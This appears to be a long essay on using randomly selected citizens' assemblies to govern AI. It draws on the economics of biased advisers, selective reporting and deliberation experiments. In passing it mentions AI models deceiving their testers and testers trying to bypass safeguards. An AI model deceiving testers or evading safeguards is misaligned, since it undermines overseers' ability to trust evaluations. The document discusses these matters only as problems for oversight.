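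Novices can rarely check the technical claims in an argument, but Goldman thinks they can learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves the strongest objections unanswered, the first probably knows more. He considers this modest evidence, and warns that a quick, fluent answer may only show good coaching. This warning is relevant to experts who speak for large companies, which can afford plenty of coaching.

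The other clues also have limits when the subject is AI. Agreement among experts is weak evidence when they all rely on one developer's test results. Strong credentials often come with a conflict of interest, because many of the people with the most experience building advanced models work for developers. Track records are more useful for judging claims that can soon be checked, such as whether a safeguard will hold, than for judging predictions of human extinction.

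Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, is more optimistic in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She argues that citizens don't need to understand the science if they can tell whether trustworthy scientists agree. Her criteria cover expertise, honesty, responsibility in handling evidence, and consensus. Signs of dishonesty include cherry-picking data, misrepresenting opponents, and having conflicts of interest, such as funding from someone who wants people to believe a particular claim. Signs of irresponsibility include avoiding peer review and repeating a claim without answering its critics.

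Anderson tested these criteria on human-caused global warming and found that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web could easily apply them. Yet American public opinion lagged well behind the scientific consensus, so people don't necessarily use a method that works. An assembly could at least give its members the time and a reason to use it. But experts don't agree on the long-run risks of AI as they do on global warming, so members would have no consensus to find.

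Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what laypeople should do when all the experts may be biased, or when nobody can tell which ones are, and suspects this is the usual situation. One option is to have the experts argue against each other. Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist, proposed a "science court" in 1967, in which scientists would argue opposing sides of a technical dispute before a panel of other scientists. The panel would rule only on the facts and leave values to politicians. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk revived the idea in *Politics and Expertise* (2021), but with ordinary citizens as the judges. Her version is less vulnerable to Rudner's problem because it doesn't depend on a clean split between facts and values.

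In a hearing on the 1,000 test records, an opposing expert would know to ask what the testers had done with the 90 doubtful ones. A layperson probably wouldn't think of the question, but she could understand the answer and decide which mistake worried her more. This seems a better use of citizens than asking them to estimate the deception rate, and the hearing also makes Goldman's evidence from debate easy to see. But the format tends to reduce a range of views to two sides, and it favours whoever can pay for better advocates. It also fails if neither side has seen the important data, so a court on AI would need some power to make developers hand over documents.

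### Proposals for AI

Recent proposals for AI give citizens different jobs. Landemore and Tang want their global assembly to help developers and governments slow down together. They compare the race to build more powerful AI to a stag hunt, a game theory scenario in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. All the hunters prefer the stag, but a hunter will settle for a hare if he doubts that the others will cooperate.

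Suppose that slowing down together is worth 4 to each of two developers, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A developer should slow down only if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to do the same. A trusted report that raised that estimate from 60% to 80% would change its decision from racing to slowing down. Landemore and Tang conclude that a slowdown needs verification and a witness whom all the parties believe. Evaluators with inside access to the companies could do much of the verifying. The witness would be an assembly that represents humanity and is independent of developers and national governments.

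This job doesn't fit neatly under aims or facts. The citizens would mainly be judging whether to believe the inspectors, and a Chinese official or a rival company might not trust the citizens' judgment more than the inspectors'. The argument also depends on the payoffs. If racing while a rival slows down were worth 5 instead of 3, each developer would do better by racing even if it were certain that the other would slow down, and no witness could help. Landemore and Tang think a lead is worth less than this because racing might ruin everyone, including the leader. A developer who considers ruin very unlikely may disagree. Disagreement about the size of the risk therefore leads to disagreement about which game the developers are playing.

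Landemore's separate plan for a worldwide consultation is closer to Christiano's division, since it would ask people what they want AI to do and what it should never do. She had earlier joined Andrew Sorota and Tang, also her co-authors on *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), in calling for a slower process held in person. In the worldwide consultation, AI models would summarise people's answers and could distort them. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 AI models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. A biased summary could change the public's aims before experts started work on how to achieve them. She suggests having several models debate the draft summary, which would leave a record of their disagreements, but admits that a few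 companies would still control all the models.

Emergencies are awkward for any plan that leaves values to citizens and technical diagnosis to specialists, because officials may have hours to act and an assembly needs weeks. Citizens could set limits beforehand, for instance by letting officials suspend a dangerous AI service for three days but requiring a legislative vote for anything longer. This is sensible, but Rudner's problem still applies, because officials allowed to act on "strong evidence" of danger must decide what counts as strong. They would have less discretion if they could act only once independent evaluators put the chance of serious harm above 1%, but the dispute would then be about how the evaluators reach their figure.

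*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a standing council of 100 randomly selected Americans to oversee the "constitutions" of AI models, the documents that set out the values and rules developers want a model to follow. After a three-month briefing, members would serve for two years and choose three constitutions. Developers would have to train their models on one of the three to qualify for federal contracts that require it, but could otherwise ignore the council's choices.

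The council would choose from drafts by developers, research organisations and members of the public who had collected at least 100,000 signatures. A government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would screen the drafts for undue risks and test how models trained on them behave. This divides the work fairly cleanly between citizens, who choose values, and experts, who report on what follows from those values. But experts from government and industry would also compile the council's training materials, so developers would help write both the options and the lessons on how to choose between them. Accepting drafts by petition offers some protection against developers' influence, but letting critics of the industry write part of those materials would offer more.

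### Objections to giving citizens this role

Cristina Lafont, a political philosopher, argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) against letting mini-publics make decisions for everyone else. Members may resemble the public when they arrive, but after weeks of study they no longer think like it. Other citizens would have to accept the members' conclusions without having followed their reasoning or being able to vote them out. Lafont calls this blind deference, and she doesn't think it becomes more democratic when people defer to ordinary citizens. She would rather use mini-publics to inform public debate or to challenge decisions officials have already made.

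Two Canadian assemblies on electoral reform avoided this problem by sending their proposals to a referendum. In the opening chapter of *Deliberative Systems*, Jane Mansbridge and co-authors report that the proposal won 58% of the vote in British Columbia and 37% in Ontario. The press in British Columbia was friendlier and spent more time explaining how the assembly there had worked. Voters learned about both assemblies mainly from journalists, who had little commercial reason to cover them in depth. A referendum gives everyone a say, but most people still vote without the understanding that an assembly is meant to produce. Lafont's objection mainly concerns legitimacy, but the change in members' views that worries her might also make those views more accurate.

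Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, doubts that AI needs special democratic bodies. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he argues that most uses of AI don't call for the kind of public justification that laws do, and that more participation would duplicate the work of existing institutions and take up a lot of people's time, which some can spare much more easily than others. He would prefer to make the agencies that already govern technology more democratic. His argument is persuasive for something like the design of a shopping assistant, but weaker for a product that might kill people who never agreed to use it, because the demand for justification is much stronger there. Even then, he could fairly ask why a new assembly would do better than a well-funded regulator that answers to an elected legislature.

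Some political scientists object that assemblies try to have democracy without politics. They argue that people mostly form their opinions in unions, churches, parties and movements, and accept compromises because they expect to deal with the same opponents again. Their example is the long argument over an American algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated it at first but had to include patients and donors' families, and the groups took a decade to reach a compromise that most of them could accept. A group chosen by lottery disbands after it reports, so the losers have little reason to respect the result. Christiano's theory partly supports this objection, because it relies on parties and interest groups to supply experts who share citizens' aims and to punish experts who mislead them. But a decade is a long time to wait for rules on a technology that changes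 as fast as AI, and developers are better organised than most of the people their products affect.

The last objection is that an assembly on AI would change very little. A sceptic might predict that 100 randomly chosen people, after several months of study, would recommend continuing AI development at roughly the present pace, perhaps a little slower, with extra rules on familiar problems such as job losses and harm to children. On this view, members could not master the subject in a few months, so they would adopt whatever most experts and policymakers already thought.

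This may well be right about the facts, and if so, Christiano would not object. But it would be a failure if members also adopted the experts' view of how much risk is acceptable. To check for this, organisers could ask members, before any expert speaks and again at the end, for the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept in return for AI's benefits. If members' answers had moved towards the experts' own, organisers could ask which new facts had changed their minds.

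## Theory: what can be learned from an adviser with a stake

An AI developer that knows how dangerous its new model is may have reasons to overstate or understate the danger. Its listeners know this and discount what it tells them, and the developer can foresee that they will. Economists have modelled this situation since the early 1980s, usually with lobbyists, consultants or stock analysts as the advisers. How much a listener can learn depends largely on whether anyone can check the advice and whether the listener knows the direction of the adviser's bias.

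### Advice that nobody can check

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the standard model of unverifiable advice, which economists call cheap talk. In the model, an adviser who knows the facts sends a message to a listener who doesn't, and the listener makes a decision that affects both.

Suppose the risk from a new AI model lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The public wants a restriction whose strictness equals the risk, from no rules at 0 to a ban at 1. The developer wants one that is less strict by an amount b, and everyone knows b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual restriction and the one it wants.

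An exact figure from the developer can't be credible. Suppose b is 0.1 and the true risk is 0.6. If the public believed the developer's figures, the developer would report 0.5 and get the restriction it wanted. If the public added 0.1 to every figure to correct for this, the developer would report 0.4. Crawford and Sobel proved that the adviser can in effect reveal only which of several intervals contains the true value.

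When b is 0.1, at most two messages are credible: "below 0.7" and "above 0.7". To see where 0.7 comes from, call the cut-off c. After hearing "below c", the public knows only that the risk is between 0 and c, so it sets the restriction at the midpoint, c/2. After "above c", it chooses (1 + c)/2. A developer whose risk is exactly c must be indifferent between the two messages, or developers just to one side of the cut-off would gain by sending the wrong one. The restriction it wants, c − b, must therefore be halfway between the two on offer:

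c − b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ + 2b.

If b is 0.1, the cut-off c is 0.7 and the two restrictions are 0.35 and 0.85. A developer with a risk of 0.7 wants 0.6, which is 0.25 away from each. A developer with a risk of 0.65 wants 0.55, so it prefers 0.35 to 0.85 and truthfully reports "below 0.7". With a cut-off of 0.5, the restrictions would be 0.25 and 0.75. This would fail because a developer with a risk of 0.55 wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.25, so it would falsely report "below 0.5".

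*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) analyses the mirror image of this case, in which the adviser wants more than the listener and the cut-off is 0.3. The public's average squared error is 0.031, compared with 0.083 without advice, so even two crude messages reduce it by more than half.

More messages become credible as the bias, b, shrinks. In *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) shows that neighbouring intervals differ in length by 4b. If b is 0.05, three intervals fit, with cut-offs at about 0.53 and 0.87. If b is 0.25, the formula puts the only cut-off at 1, so every developer sends the same message and the public learns nothing.

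The intervals are narrowest at the dangerous end of the scale. With b at 0.05, "above 0.87" covers about an eighth of the scale, while "below 0.53" covers more than half. An assembly that is sure a developer wants to play down risk can therefore learn more from the developer's warnings than from its reassurances.

The developer loses from this vagueness too, because in this version of the model both sides do better on average when the messages reveal more. A developer that doesn't yet know how its AI system will perform would gain by binding itself to report honestly, for instance by giving outside inspectors the right to publish. The promise has to be binding because the developer may regret it once the results are in.

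The model assumes that the developer would accept stricter rules if it knew the risk was higher. That seems plausible for a catastrophe that would ruin the company, but less so for harm that falls mostly on strangers. If the developer wants as little restriction as possible whatever the risk, *Signaling Games* (2007) shows that cheap talk can't inform anyone, because the developer will always send whichever message brings the lightest rules. The model also assumes that the public knows how large b is, but for AI companies the public can only guess. Finally, it assumes that the developer knows the risk. The developer may know how often an AI model deceived its testers, but it doesn't know the chance of human extinction. An assembly could at most learn the company's best estimate of that chance, which may be badly wrong even if it is sincere.

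Distrust can also be self-fulfilling. If an assembly has decided to ignore developers, they gain nothing by making their advice informative. Their advice may then carry no information, in which case the assembly is right to ignore it. This outcome is always possible in a cheap-talk model, even when the adviser and the listener want the same thing.

An adviser's comparisons are sometimes more credible than its overall claims. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who earns the same from selling either. The buyer wouldn't believe a claim that both are excellent, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. An assembly might learn something by asking a developer whether its model would be more useful to hackers or to people designing biological weapons, even if it couldn't trust the company's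 account of the overall danger. But this works only if the developer doesn't care which danger the rules address. A company that earns most of its revenue from programmers would probably prefer rules about biological weapons to rules about hacking.

### Evidence that developers can withhold but not fake

Developers also have test logs, incident reports and training records. A company can withhold these, but forging them is much riskier than offering an optimistic opinion. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) find that when information is verifiable, a listener may learn everything relevant from a single adviser with a stake, provided the listener is sophisticated and understands both the subject and the adviser's preferences.

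This works because the public treats silence as a bad sign. Suppose each developer has measured how often its model misbehaves, and the rate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Each wants its rate to look low. If none of them published, the public would assume a rate of 50%, so every developer with a lower rate would publish. The remaining silent developers would average 75%, which gives those between 50% and 75% a reason to publish as well. The public would then assume 87.5% for those still silent, and so on, until only a developer with a rate of 100% has nothing to gain by publishing and the public can infer its rate from its silence.

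The process stops early if the public doesn't know which tests the developers ran. Suppose one company in four never ran the test and can't prove it. Companies whose models misbehave more than 67% of the time will now keep quiet. They make up a third of those that ran the test, or a quarter of the total, so half of the silent companies are hiding a result and the rest never ran the test. The hidden results average 83% and the public assumes 50% for an untested model, so it estimates 67% for any silent company. A company whose model misbehaves 95% of the time can pass for one at 67%, while the untested companies look worse than they probably are.

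This second version is closer to the situation in AI. A developer can test a model privately, adjust the model or the test, and try again, and outsiders may never learn how many attempts it made. Requiring developers to register each important test before running it would make missing results visible.

Some claims are also easier to verify than others. *Signaling Games* gives the example of a pianist, who can prove by playing that she is at least that good, but can't prove that she is no better. Similarly, a developer can prove that a model is able to plan a cyberattack by showing it do so. Proving that it can't is much harder, because the testers may not have found the right prompt. The chain of disclosures begins with the safest companies proving that they are safe, so it may hardly begin when they would have to prove what a model can't do.

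The argument also depends on listeners noticing what is missing. If an assembly's members judge only the evidence in front of them, a developer loses nothing by leaving evidence out. Organisers could reduce this problem by asking every witness for a list of the relevant tests, including unfinished ones and those whose results the company won't share.

Much of what a developer tells an assembly will fall between cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, and hard proof. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats these as the two ends of a continuum. A company that misdescribes a secret test result risks a leak or a lawsuit, so its account is more credible than cheap talk, though how much more depends on the chance that somebody will find out.

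### Adding a second adviser

Milgrom and Roberts find that when listeners are unsophisticated or badly informed, competition between advisers is not generally enough to bring out the truth, although it can be if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, reach a similar conclusion about unverifiable advice. In their model, a decision-maker consults two biased experts in turn. Consulting the second never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions.

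Suppose the risk is 0.6 and two developers each want a restriction of 0.5, which is 0.1 below the risk. The first reports a risk of 0.5. The second hears this and could correct it, but agrees because 0.5 is the restriction it wants.

Questioning the two developers separately might work better. Wolitzky describes a scheme in which the listener believes the advisers when they agree and responds to any disagreement with an action they both dislike. If the public banned the technology whenever the developers' risk estimates differed, neither could gain by distorting its estimate alone. But they could still agree beforehand to distort their estimates by the same amount, and a government is unlikely to ban a technology because two companies' estimates differ slightly.

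Suppose a campaign group replaces the second developer. The group also knows the risk, and wants a restriction 0.1 above it. The developer again reports 0.5, when the truth is 0.6. The public can't simply believe the group's objection, because the group has its own reason to exaggerate, but the public can ask whether the objection would make sense if the developer were being honest. If the risk were 0.5, the group would want a restriction of 0.6, and would prefer 0.5 to anything above 0.7. So if the group demands 0.71, the public can infer that the developer's figure is too low, and act on the group's figure instead. A developer that foresees this will admit to 0.6, because it prefers a restriction of 0.6 to one of 0.71.

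The same reasoning fails near the top of the scale. If the true risk is 0.9 and the developer reports 0.81, only a demand above 1.01 would be convincing, but no demand can be stricter than a ban. In this example, understatement is therefore hardest to expose when the risk is highest. Krishna and Morgan find that a longer debate, in which the experts can rebut each other, may bring out the whole truth.

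That is a good argument for cross-examination in an assembly, but it holds only if both advisers know the facts, and campaign groups rarely know what developers know. Former employees and evaluators with inside access know more, but there are few of them, and confidentiality agreements may limit what they can tell an assembly. Rival developers are also well informed. They are probably biased in the same direction on rules that would slow the whole industry, but they might be useful critics of one another's products.

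### When the public doesn't know which way a developer leans

So far we have assumed the public knows that the developer wants lighter rules. But developers can also gain by exaggerating risk, through publicity or rules that hurt smaller rivals more. The same company can have reasons to downplay risk and reasons to exaggerate it, and which are stronger may change from one question to the next.

An adviser can convey less when listeners are unsure whether the adviser is biased. *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (Morgan and Stocken, 2003) considers investors who don't know whether an analyst's incentives match their own, and shows that any such doubt prevents the analyst from revealing everything. Under certain conditions, honest analysts can credibly convey bad news, but they can never credibly convey good news, because a biased analyst would have reported the same thing. *Credibility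 and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts* (Blanes i Vidal, 2003) predicted that investors would therefore react more to bad news than to good, and that this difference would be larger when they already suspected the analyst of bias. A large database of earnings forecasts supported both predictions.

If AI companies were like these analysts, an assembly could give their warnings extra weight. For example, OpenAI's admission that Astra fell short of its standards is hard to explain as a way of selling Astra. But the analysts in these models are either honest or too optimistic. If some advisers may gain by warning of danger, a warning may not be against the speaker's interest.

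*Manipulative Disclosure* (Mezzetti, 2020) considers an adviser that must report a range containing the true value but can make the range as wide as it likes. The listener doesn't know which way the adviser leans. Suppose one developer faces a risk of 0.6 and another faces a risk of 0.4, but both want a restriction of 0.5, the second perhaps to burden its competitors. Both report that the risk is "between 0.4 and 0.6". The public can't tell them apart and chooses 0.5, so each gets the restriction it wanted without stating anything false.

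If the public had known that the developer wanted lighter rules, it would have assumed the top of the range, 0.6. The developer would have foreseen this and had nothing to gain from being vague. Mezzetti shows that in this setting a listener who knows the direction of the bias learns the whole truth, however strong the bias is. Advisers therefore prefer to keep their leanings unclear. On this account, an assembly should worry more about which way a witness leans than about how much money the witness has at stake.

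Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, find that requiring advisers to reveal their bias can backfire when their advice is unverifiable, and that in many cases both sides do better if the bias stays hidden. Suppose a developer has a bias of 0.25 that is equally likely to point up or down. If the public knows the direction, as in the earlier example, no message is informative. If it doesn't, "high" and "low" both carry some information. A developer that wants lighter rules reports "high" only when the risk is above 0.75, and one that wants stricter rules does so whenever it is above 0.25. The public should then expect a risk of about 0.69 on hearing "high" and about 0.31 on hearing "low". Because the bias could go in either direction, the public has no reason to discount either message completely.

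An assembly would know that OpenAI sells AI, but its members also need to be able to tell what OpenAI would gain from a particular answer. Organisers can make this easier by asking narrow questions. A developer asked whether its finished model is safe enough to sell next month has a fairly clear reason to say yes. If asked how powerful its models will be in three years, it may exaggerate to attract investors. Its interest is harder to identify when the question is whether every developer should need a licence, because a licence might cost a large company money and also protect it from competition. Members could allow for the company's interest when judging its answer to the first question, but to judge its answer to the last they would need evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word. Experiments are needed to find out how real listeners use information about an adviser's interests.

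### Misleading people with honest results

A company can also mislead the public using only honest research by other people. Suppose ten independent laboratories each test a product that is in fact harmful. The tests are competent, but each has a 30% chance of missing the harm. On average three laboratories will miss it, and the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. All ten publish their reports, but the company sends only the reassuring ones to journalists, legislators and the people writing an assembly's briefing.

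Suppose also that a test of a harmless product raises a false alarm 30% of the time. A citizen who begins at even odds, reads the three reassuring reports and thinks they are the only ones should put the chance that the product is harmful at

0.3³ / (0.3³ + 0.7³) = 7%.

Someone who has read all ten reports, seven of them alarming, should put the probability at 97%. The citizen reasoned correctly from the reports she read, and her only mistake was to assume there were no others.

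The philosophers James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner modelled selective reporting in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020), with the tobacco industry in mind. In their simulations, scientists test two options and share their results, while policymakers learn from some of the scientists and from a propagandist. The propagandist passes on only the real results that, by chance, favour the worse option. Policymakers can become confident that the worse option is better even when the scientists reach the correct conclusion.

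Small studies help the propagandist because they more often miss an effect by chance. If the ten laboratories had pooled their tests in one study, and cleared the product only if more than half of the tests found nothing, the chance of a reassuring result would have dropped from 97% to 5%. Much AI testing seems closer to ten small studies than to one large one, because running a model through another set of questions is cheap and a developer can choose among many sets.

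A critic with the opposite bias could solve the problem in this example by sending the assembly the seven alarming reports. The assembly would then have the full record, even if each side sent only the reports that helped its case. But this safeguard works only when the critic can see the reports, so it protects an assembly better against selective use of published research than against selective use of a developer's private tests.

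Even a complete record may mislead if industry money has influenced who does the research. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner describe how a company can bias a field without corrupting any individual scientist. Researchers honestly prefer different methods, and some methods are more likely to produce results that the company likes. The company funds researchers who already use those methods. They publish more, gain prominence and attract followers, and the field gradually moves towards their methods. In Holman and Bruner's historical case, companies supported researchers who judged drugs for irregular heartbeats by whether they suppressed the irregular beats. The drugs did so, but a large trial later found that some of them made patients more likely to die.

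Suppose half of the laboratories use a method that misses the harm 50% of the time, and the other half use one that misses it 10% of the time. The average miss rate is 30%, as before. If funding gradually shifts the field until nine laboratories in ten use the weaker method, the average rises to 46%. Neither publishing every result nor registering every test would correct this. An assembly would have to ask who chose the methods and which harms those methods are likely to miss.

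AI developers are well placed to influence research in this way because they employ many of the people who design safety tests, and they decide which outsiders can study their unreleased models. They can bias research without intending to. A company might sincerely prefer to work with researchers whose methods it finds sensible, and those could easily be the researchers whose methods rarely reveal anything that would delay a release.

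## Experiments: does discussion make groups more accurate?

Even honest and complete evidence helps an assembly only if its members use it well. Sunstein expects discussion to push a group further in whatever direction it already leans, while Fishkin thinks good design can prevent this. To test whether discussion improves accuracy, psychologists can ask groups questions with known answers, such as how many lifts the Empire State Building has. Members answer alone, find out what others think, and then answer again.

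### Seeing other people's estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions about Swiss geography and crime. The students sat in separate cubicles and couldn't talk. They answered each question five times and earned money for getting close. Between rounds they saw the group's average estimate, everyone's estimates or, in a control condition, nothing.

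When students saw other people's estimates, their own converged, but the group's combined estimate didn't get significantly closer to the truth. The students still became more confident. The true figure also tended to fall near the edge of the group's range of answers, or outside it. An official who consulted such a group would have seen close agreement and might have trusted it too much.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, got a more encouraging result from a larger experiment. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate things like the number of sweets in a jar. Some joined networks of 40 in which each person saw the average estimate of their neighbours, and everyone had the same number of neighbours. After two rounds of revision, the average person's error had fallen by 23% and the error of the group's average by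 10%. In a control condition, where people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, the group's average didn't improve. The networks probably did better because people with accurate first estimates changed them less, so other people's estimates moved towards theirs.

In his dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018), Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of this size. This criticism seems fair, so the Zurich result is weak evidence that influence never helps.

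Other groups of 40 had one randomly chosen member whose estimate reached far more people than anyone else's. On average these groups didn't improve. The error of the group's average fell by 43% when the central member's estimate pulled it towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the other way. A star witness at an assembly is in much the same position as that central member. She probably knows more than a random participant, but the whole group's accuracy still depends on whether she is right.

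### Talking it over

None of these people could explain their answers to each other, but Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) let participants do so in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*. At an event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people answered eight factual questions alone, including the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute per question to agree on an answer, and afterwards everyone answered all eight again.

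The main analysis covers the 280 groups with complete records, or 1,400 people. Averaging the agreed answers of four groups gave an error 49% smaller than averaging the first estimates of all 1,400 people. Answering a second time doesn't explain the improvement, because the crowd's error fell by less than 3% on the questions that nobody had discussed. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 100 students, the average answer of four student groups was more accurate than the average first estimate of the whole Buenos Aires crowd.

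However, one group's agreed answer was no better than the average of five independent estimates. Discussion made estimates more alike within groups but more different between them, so the groups' errors cancelled out when the researchers averaged across groups. An assembly of 100 that debates as a single body loses this advantage. It would do better to have 20 tables reach their own answers before hearing from each other, although all 20 could still share a mistake from the same briefing.

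The groups seem to have reasoned together rather than just combined their first estimates. Their answers were more accurate than those given by seven simple rules for combining the estimates, such as taking the median or following the most confident member. Stafford, in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, describes a follow-up in which some groups were told to break a question into parts, for example estimating the goals in a World Cup by multiplying the number of matches by the goals in a typical match. These groups did better by 0.26 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. People who used the method on their own didn't get the same benefit.

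Larger groups of strangers did less well in an experiment reported in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020). In the experiment, 100 groups of 20 people had three minutes to discuss a numerical question in an online chatroom. The average estimate improved in 54 of the groups, about what chance would produce. Groups tended to improve when their most talkative member's first estimate was on the same side of the average as the true answer, but talkative people were no more accurate than quiet ones.

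Whether a talkative member helps therefore depends on the first estimates. Suppose five people guess 60, 70, 80, 90 and 300, which average 120. If the truth is 100, four of the five are on the correct side of the average, so a slight pull towards whoever talks most will probably help. If the truth is 150, only one is, and the pull will probably do harm. In the experiment, discussion made 69% of groups more accurate when most members began on the correct side, and 40% when most began on the wrong side. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reached a similar conclusion from four earlier datasets covering 2,885 people.

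### Answers that people can prove

Discussion improves a group's accuracy much more when somebody can prove the answer. In *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, Mercier and Claidière (2021) tested 1,958 visitors to a science festival in 11 French cities, in groups averaging almost 60 people. Visitors worked on a problem alone for five minutes and then discussed it with the people sitting near them.

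In one logic puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, though the puzzle can seem unanswerable because it doesn't say whether Linda is married. If she is, she is looking at John, who is unmarried, and if she isn't, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. The share of correct answers rose from 12% before discussion to 84% afterwards. Across this puzzle and another, most members had the right answer in only two of 13 groups before discussion, and in all 13 afterwards.

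Gains on factual questions were smaller. When groups estimated the goals scored in the 2010 World Cup, the average person's error fell from 96 to 52, but the group averages didn't reliably improve. All six groups that estimated the number of lifts in the Empire State Building, which has 73, improved their averages, but the typical error only fell from 55 to 48. Mercier and Claidière also asked how much compensation a worker should get for losing a little finger, but drew no strong conclusions from the replies, partly because the question has no correct answer.

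People seem to need to hear the reasoning as well as the answer. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* used a version of the Delphi method, in which people see others' answers and then revise their own. Groups easily went wrong when a question had a compelling but false answer. An earlier experiment by Claidière, Mercier and a colleague compared talking to neighbours with silently looking at their answers, and accuracy rose faster among those who talked. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested panels of three or four people as part of research on supervising AI systems, and found that debate helped the human judges.

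### When each member knows something different

One person may have the whole solution to a logic puzzle, but on other problems a group can find the best answer only by combining what its members know. Psychologists study these problems with a task called a hidden profile.

Suppose three officials must choose between two safety plans, A and B, and every advantage counts equally. Plan A has three advantages, which all the officials know about. Plan B has four. All the officials know about one of them, and each official also knows about one that the others don't. Each official knows of three advantages for A and two for B, so all of them arrive preferring A. If they pooled what they knew, they would see that B is better by four to three.

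They may never find out, because facts that everyone knows are more likely to come up. Suppose each official mentions any given fact with probability one half. A fact that all three know comes up with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 88%, while a fact that only one knows comes up half the time. The chance that all three of B's hidden advantages come up is only one in eight. The officials may also end the discussion early because they already agree.

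Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of hidden profiles from over 25 years. Groups whose members held different pieces of evidence were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members each had all the evidence. Groups tended to choose better when they discussed more of the evidence that only one member knew. Citing this work, *Quality of group decisions by board members* adds that groups tend to stick with the option most members preferred before the discussion.

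This is a serious problem for an assembly on AI, where one person may know the most important fact. A nurse might have watched a chatbot mislead a patient, or a former employee might know that a developer cut a safety test short. The rest of the group could overlook either fact while discussing the briefing. Organisers could ask members and witnesses to write down what they know that others may not, and have a facilitator read these notes out before anyone states a preference. Even that relies on people being willing to share, and a developer's witness might have a reason to hide something, unlike the officials in the example.

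### Informing people outside the room

Most people will never sit on an assembly, so an assembly's effect on public judgement depends largely on what others learn from its report. The best evidence comes from the Citizens' Initiative Review, which began in Oregon. A panel of 20 to 24 randomly selected voters spends four or five days questioning campaigners and experts about a ballot proposal. The panel then writes a page of key facts and the strongest arguments on each side, and Oregon includes this page in the official pamphlet it mails to every registered voter.

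In *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge*, Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues (2023) pooled experiments on 13 of these reviews in five American states, with 10,872 voters in total. Shortly before each election, researchers randomly chose which voters would see the panel's statement, then asked them whether various claims about the proposal were true.

Among voters who didn't see the statement, 44% of answers were correct. Reading it raised the figure by about ten percentage points and reduced wrong answers by about eight. The average effect was small, at 0.18 standard deviations, but it appeared for 12 of the 13 proposals and was similar for Democrats and Republicans. In a smaller set of reviews, people who read only the panel's statement answered correctly 50% of the time, compared with 44% for those who read only the state's official guide. The statements occasionally misled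 people. Readers did significantly worse on three of 69 claims, although none of these results remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Voters answered straight after reading, so the gains may have faded by election day. The experiments also show that a panel can pass on facts, but they don't show that it judged the proposal well. A panel that had misunderstood something important would probably spread its mistake just as effectively. According to *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review* (2018), reading one panel's statement also changed how people intended to vote, which can't be marked right or wrong as answers to factual questions can.

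These results still support Lafont's preference for mini-publics that inform public debate instead of deciding for everyone. Voters could use a panel's one-page statement on an AI bill to learn what the bill would require and whom it would cover. The statement would be less reliable on whether a developer's safeguards work, unless the panel had independent evidence.

### How far the results apply to AI risk

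Organisers can easily get independent first estimates by asking members to write down their views before anyone speaks, then keeping the tables apart until each has reached an answer. This prevents members from influencing each other too early, but they may still arrive with the same mistake.

Checkable answers are harder to find. If one member thinks users can bypass a model's safeguards, a tester can try it in front of everyone, and the assembly should then do about as well as the French groups did on logic puzzles. Nobody can demonstrate the chance of human extinction this way. Members also can't know whether the truth lies above or below their average estimate, so they can't tell whether a persuasive speaker is moving that estimate closer to the truth.

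Even the choice of average matters. In the Zurich experiment, the true number of murders was 198. The students' ordinary average was 838 because a few guesses were enormous, while their geometric mean, which gives less weight to very large numbers, was 174. The researchers could tell that the geometric mean was closer because they knew the true number. Suppose half of an assembly puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and the other half at 10%. The ordinary average is about 5% and the geometric mean is 1%, and no one can check which is closer.

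Governments could improve shared evidence more than any other condition, because developers hold much of the evidence and the law could make them disclose more. Without shared evidence, more discussion may mostly make members surer of what they already believe. The Zurich students became more confident, but their groups did not become more accurate, so an assembly's confident consensus about extinction would be poor evidence that its estimate was right.

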